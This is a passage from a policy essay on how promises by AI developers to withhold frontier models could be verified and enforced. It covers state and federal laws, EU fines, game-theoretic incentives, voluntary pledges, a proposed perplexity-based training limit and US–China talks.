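The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements but does not search for undisclosed models, and the law does not require the company to keep a full list of models or copies. The company may make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes. An auditor who sees summaries of four models might reasonably conclude that the company complied, even if a fifth was running on a cluster nobody mentioned.

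The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have a better chance of finding that model because they would stay longer and could ask for records at any time. But in early September 2026 the bill was still with House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill also has a drawback, because it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsor's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill is aimed at. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares those state laws with the earlier draft that the bill grew from. That draft would have protected whistleblowers and limited preemption to three years. The summary of the bill mentions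 neither whistleblower protection nor an end date for preemption.

### A duty to report and a duty to withhold

A developer could meet all of California's reporting duties and still break a promise to keep a model from all outsiders for two years. For example, it could start selling the model after six months, having sent the state two summaries of the internal risks and published a transparency report on the day of the launch. A developer that kept the promise could still be fined for forgetting to send the summaries.

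The state laws offer one way to make a non-release commitment binding. In all three states, a large developer violates the law if it doesn't comply with its own published framework. If the developer wrote the commitment into that framework and then broke it, the attorney general could sue. SB 53 would then protect safety staff who reported the breach to the authorities, because they would be reporting a violation of the law.

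The weakness is that developers can change their frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could apparently delete a commitment to withhold a model, release the model the next day and disclose the change weeks later. A framework could require public notice before any such change, but the developer could delete that requirement too.

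All three laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The bans could apply to a developer that says no outsider can use a model because it is too dangerous, while a partner has a working login. They wouldn't apply to Anthropic's statement that it did "not currently have plans" to release Model 2, unless Anthropic had such plans at the time. The laws exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This makes the bans more useful against lies about who has access now than against later changes of plan.

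The EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act could both force a developer to withhold a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The FRONTIER Act would also cover internal use. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless renewed on a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. Authorities could use either power to stop a release they judged dangerous, but a developer's broken promise to withhold a model would probably not be grounds on its own.

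### When a public promise becomes enforceable

Older, more general laws can also apply to a promise of non-release. American law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, has to show that a company was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. If a bank bought services from a developer because the developer promised to keep its best hacking model away from everyone else, the bank could plausibly argue that the promise mattered. Someone with a free chatbot account would find that harder to argue. The case would be strong if the developer kept advertising the promise after secretly giving a partner access, and weak if it made the promise sincerely and later withdrew it openly.

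The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order against the company, and the company can be fined if it violates the order. But the FTC can open an inquiry before anyone has shown that a company broke the law, and it can compel companies to hand over documents. It could therefore learn about internal models that don't appear in any summary sent to a state.

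Securities law protects investors by banning false statements about important facts in connection with the sale of shares, whether a company is listed on a stock exchange or sells its shares privately. A listed developer must also publish regular financial reports and describe the main risks to its business, which would give outsiders more statements to compare with its promises.

Securities law is more useful against a false claim that a model's weights are secure than against a deliberate release, because investors who sue for damages generally have to show that they lost money. If a developer broke its promise and sold the withheld model, its revenue might well rise, and its shareholders would have little to sue over. They would have a much stronger case if the developer had hidden a theft of the weights and its shares fell when the news came out.

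A promise to the general public usually isn't a contract, because nobody gives the developer anything in return. The same promise can be binding if it is part of an agreement with a customer, investor or business partner. The other party could then ask a court to block a planned release. If the developer was about to publish the weights, a court order would be far more useful than compensation. Compensation is also hard to calculate, since a release may mostly harm people outside the contract. The two sides could agree on a sum in advance, though courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is really a penalty. A bigger problem is that the two sides can usually agree to drop the clause, and the public might never know that it existed.

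A government could instead make non-release a condition of a licence to train or run frontier models, so that a developer that broke its promise could lose the right to operate them. None of these laws creates such a licence. The registration requirements in New York and Illinois come closest, but they set no conditions on release, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers rather than developers.

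### Whether the fines are large enough

A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds what the developer gains from the violation. If the developer has a 50% chance of being caught and fined, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $500,000. The table applies the same calculation to the highest fines in each law. For the FRONTIER Act, it assumes a single violation lasting 30 days.

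| Law | Maximum fine | Gains it would deter at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Below $500,000 |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Below $500,000, then below $1.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and audit duties | $1 million per violation per day | Below $15 million |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal penalties for wilful violations | Below $150 million |
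| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Below $750 million for a company with $50 billion in turnover |

If a partner offered $100 million for secret access to a withheld model, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter the developer even if it was certain to be caught. The maximum European fine for the company in the table would be $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the same gain if the chance of paying it was above about 7%. Either fine would apply only if the secret access broke the law. Under the state laws, that could depend on whether the developer had put the promise in its framework, lied about the access or failed to publish a transparency report.

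The state fines might add up to more than the table shows, because the laws don't specify how to count violations. If a court in New York treated secret access for each of 100 customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $298 million. But only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and a court could set them well below the maximum. Developers could also lose customers, staff and the goodwill of governments, and for a large company these losses could easily matter more than a state fine.

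Better verification makes any fine a stronger deterrent by raising the chance that the developer has to pay it. Raising that chance from 20% to 60% has the same effect in this calculation as tripling the fine. Under the state laws, however, even perfect verification would deter a developer only when it stood to gain less than the fine, so legislators would have to raise the fines too.

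## Enforcing a commitment among companies and states

A fine reduces what a developer gains by breaking its promise to withhold a model. But the developer also loses something by keeping the promise, and how much it loses depends mostly on whether competitors sell a similar model in the meantime.

### Two developers with the same choice

Suppose developers A and B have trained equally strong models, and each decides every month whether to withhold or release its model. The payoffs below are invented. They combine a developer's revenue, its research lead and its share of the damage if something goes wrong, in points per month.

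| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A releases | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies do better when both withhold than when both release. But whatever A does, B gains by releasing, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if A withholds and 1 instead of 0 if A releases. The same is true of A, so without an agreement both release. If A promises to withhold unconditionally, B still does best by releasing, and A gets 0.

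A might withhold anyway if it worried more about accidents than B did. Suppose A thinks a second release would make a disaster more likely, so that releasing alongside B is worth −1 to A instead of 1. A then withholds, B releases and gets the whole market, and neither has a reason to change course.

A could instead promise to withhold only for as long as B does. Suppose they agree on 12 months, B secretly breaks the agreement at the start, and A finds out after *d* months and releases its own model. B gets 5 points a month until then and 1 point a month afterwards, for a total of

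5*d* + (12 − *d*) = 12 + 4*d*

B would earn 36 points by keeping the agreement, so it would gain by cheating only if *d*, the delay before A notices, were more than six months. A would notice a public launch at once, so its conditional promise would deter one without inspections. If B secretly gave a partner access, A might not notice for nine months, and B would earn 48 points. If shared verification cut the delay to three months, B would earn only 24 points and would do better to keep the agreement. A penalty of more than 12 points would also make nine months of cheating worse for B than keeping the agreement. The penalty would have to be more than 24 points if B had only a 50% chance of incurring it.

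A would carry out this threat by releasing a model it considered too dangerous to release, and the public would bear much of the harm. B may also guess that A is too worried about the danger to ever do it. Fines, cancelled contracts and lost access to chips are better penalties because they don't put a second dangerous model on the market.

Conditional promises also become more likely to fail as more companies join. If six developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping an agreement for a year, the chance that all six keep it is about 74%. An agreement that ended at the first breach would often collapse, so the consequences of a minor breach should be small. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree not to sell their best products may look like a cartel unless a government approves the arrangement.

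### How voluntary promises have held

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models. Four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the twenty had not. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve provided for later updates.

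In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

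One criticism is that the pledge now lapses when it is most needed, because developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when Anthropic would lack a significant lead. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and outsiders can't check that judgment without knowing what its rivals have built internally. The argument against pausing alone is good, but it supports a promise to pause together with rivals at least as well as it supports dropping the pledge. Under the new terms, a rival that wanted Anthropic to pause would first have to fall well behind, which few companies would accept.

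Decisions to withhold a single product have held up better. OpenAI canceled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra when the model fell short of the standard set for it, but the company was selling a successor seven weeks later, so it may have given up fairly little.

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia voluntarily agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. Each company also agreed to have an internal team make sure that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor assess the controls, and a board committee receive the reports. The one-page document sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Elon Musk described it as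 "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies assessing only their own work (Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026)).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the administration and the companies set on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They are to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then. Some auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit against.

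None of the four measures restricts release, so a company could publish the weights of its strongest model and still comply with the Accord, as long as its controls and audits were in order. The Accord could still help with non-release, because each company will have an auditor that could also check a promise to withhold a model if the company asked.

### A common limit on development

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to take their models past a set limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, but he gave neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

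Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *n* tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. kv.by's *OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ* reports that once scores fell below 0.8, new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared that nobody could have predicted for that level. Pachocki expects the next major changes between 0.68 and 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token is about 37% at a score of 0.99, 45% at 0.8 and 50% at 0.69.

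Such a limit would restrict the development of models but not their release. Suppose developers agreed not to train any model to a score below 0.70. A developer could still publish the weights of a model that scored 0.72, however good it was at hacking, but could not train a model to 0.68, even for its own staff. The limit would cover the dangers of internal use and of a hidden research lead, which a promise not to release a model doesn't address. A developer would have to make both promises to guard against these dangers as well as those of release.

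Verifying the limit would be unusual because a dishonest developer would want its model to do badly on the test. It could submit an early checkpoint, add small random errors to the weights, or exclude text similar to the test's from the training data. The verifier would have to know about every large training run, confirm that the weights it tests came from that run, and compare the score with the model's performance on other tasks. This should still be easier than finding one hidden copy of a finished model.

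Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, an objection Microsoft's AI chief raised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. If the logarithms for a passage add up to −200, a model that divides it into 250 tokens scores 0.8, while one that divides it into 200 tokens scores 1.0, although both predict the passage equally well. Scoring per character would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same test passages.

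Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, acknowledges a more serious gap, which is that written reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning. This is presumably why Pachocki also wants to use "other measurements".

Somebody would also have to judge when developers had met the safety milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but the proposal doesn't specify how to measure success or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A common limit would probably hurt the leading developer most, since its rivals could catch up while it waited. OpenAI deserves some credit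 for proposing one, but the proposal doesn't give a number for the limit, so nobody can tell yet which company it would stop first.

### What states would have to agree

An agreement among American companies doesn't bind Chinese companies such as Z.ai or Moonshot, and no company can inspect a government's own laboratory. Covering those companies and laboratories would require a non-release agreement between states.

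Each state would first declare the sites that hold the weights of covered models, along with its large groups of AI chips. Inspectors would need the right to visit those sites routinely, and undeclared ones at short notice when they had grounds for suspicion. MIRI compares such visits to those under the START nuclear weapons treaty. Governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most valuable facilities, so they would probably insist on limits to what inspectors could see or take away.

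The agreement would also need a body to judge the evidence. If a withheld model appeared on the internet, for example, its home state might blame a thief. The agreement could weaken this excuse by making each state responsible for guarding the weights and reporting any theft within hours. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a state that breaks its nuclear commitments to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any punishment there. To avoid these vetoes, the agreement could impose penalties automatically once inspectors confirmed a breach, unless most members voted to stop them.

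Penalties would have to rise with the seriousness of the breach. A gap in the records might lead to questions and an extra visit. Members could suspend chip deliveries over a refused inspection or an unregistered copy, and take wider trade measures over a deliberate release. Suspending deliveries is attractive because few companies make the best chips, but it works slowly. It would delay the next training run, but the chips a country already owned would keep working.

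The United States has also used up much of this leverage. On 16 November it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the best chip China can buy with a licence is the H200, and China is ordering few of them while it develops its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. But the United States already refuses to sell China its best chips for competitive reasons, so it has less to take away after a breach. China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest restrictions, and China has previously banned exports to the United States of critical minerals such as gallium and germanium.

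Most detailed proposals cover training more fully than release. MIRI, which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, wants states to be able to verify a halt. Besides inspections and chip tracking, its governance team suggests designing chips that can run finished models but not train new ones. These chips would help enforce a ban on training but wouldn't stop anyone from running a withheld model. Another of the team's ideas, which suits non-release better, is for states to test each other's models inside secure processors that confirm the tested weights are the same as the deployed ones. If an agreement allowed release only after a model passed certain tests, this would stop a developer from submitting a weaker model for testing.

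| Proposal | What it would limit | How others would check | Main gap for non-release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's governance team | Large training runs, or models that fail agreed tests | Inspections, tracked chips, reruns of logged work, secure tests | A hidden copy can run on a few chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Large-scale AI work that a treaty restricts | Six layers, from chip features to national intelligence | Small-scale use may escape notice |
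| Pachocki | Training past a common limit | Not specified | Developers could publish any model within the limit |

### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by 24 September the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, while China was promoting its open-source models to the rest of the world. Those models would be a problem for any agreement on non-release. Chinese developers often publish their weights, while the leading American companies mostly sell hosted access, so a ban on publishing strong models would hurt China more.

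Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the meeting they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

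Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The incident channel could be useful sooner, depending on the details. The investor Stephen Wu asks in the same article whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, and who would be at each end of the line. If stolen models counted, one government could warn the other that weights had leaked, so that the second government doesn't mistake the leak for a deliberate release.

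British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "pact" on common AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico. Few people know what form the pact would take, and Burnham would need both the United States and China to accept it.

### Why prevention matters more than punishment

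A developer that secretly gives a partner hosted access to a withheld model can end the breach by closing the partner's account, so faster detection is very valuable. If the harm builds up at a steady rate, finding the breach after one month instead of two cuts the harm in half.

After a developer publishes the weights, nobody can end the breach. If people download 10,000 copies and the authorities delete 99% of them, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can post it again. Sanctions also lose much of their usual purpose. A government normally offers to lift them once the other side reverses what it did, but no developer or state can reverse a publication. The sanctions may deter the next breach without reducing the harm from this one.

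Governments could still order cloud companies and download sites to drop the model, which would deter people who can't run it themselves, and software makers could fix flaws faster. But determined attackers with their own chips would continue to use the model.

Inspectors have little time to stop a publication once it starts, since uploading a 750-gigabyte model at 100 megabytes a second takes about two hours. They therefore have to rely on caps on outgoing data, divided keys and signs that a release is coming. Staff usually have to prepare download files, write documentation and arrange hosting before a release, and an embedded evaluator could notice any of these. An agreement could also require 30 days' public notice before any publication to give others time to object. Z.ai offered its service for two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which might have been long enough for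 an objection if any international body had had the power to act on one.

### Incumbents and surveillance

Strict enforcement could protect the companies that are already ahead. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the Accord's signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so they would comply at once if Congress turned the Accord into law, while smaller companies and developers of open models would have to pay to catch up. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also described the leading developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

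The cost of audits is the easier part of this objection to answer. A $500,000 audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 5% for one with $10 million. Exempting small companies would leave laboratories such as SSI unaudited, so public funding for small companies' audits would be better.

A harder problem is that a ban on publishing strong models would let companies that sell hosted access carry on as before, while removing some of their cheapest competition. Subsidies would not change that, but the agreement could at least require those companies to give outside researchers and defenders access on fair terms. It could also expire after a fixed time unless its members renewed it. An end date makes sense anyway, since other developers usually match a model within months.

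Enforcement could also justify intrusive surveillance. Because a withheld model needs so few chips to run, a government trying to find every copy would have a reason to search offices, read private logs and question employees. It could use the same powers against critics or to steal trade secrets. MIRI replies that most ordinary processors and graphics chips outside data centers are too weak to need monitoring for now. But it expects that states will have to revise what they monitor as algorithms improve, so this exemption could shrink. The exemption also suits a ban on large training runs better than a ban on running a finished model.

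A better approach is to monitor only the few sites that hold the weights, using hashes and small random samples to limit what inspectors learn. This works only while the weights stay at those sites. After a leak, a government would have to either accept that some copies will survive or search a very large number of private computers, with little chance of finding every copy.
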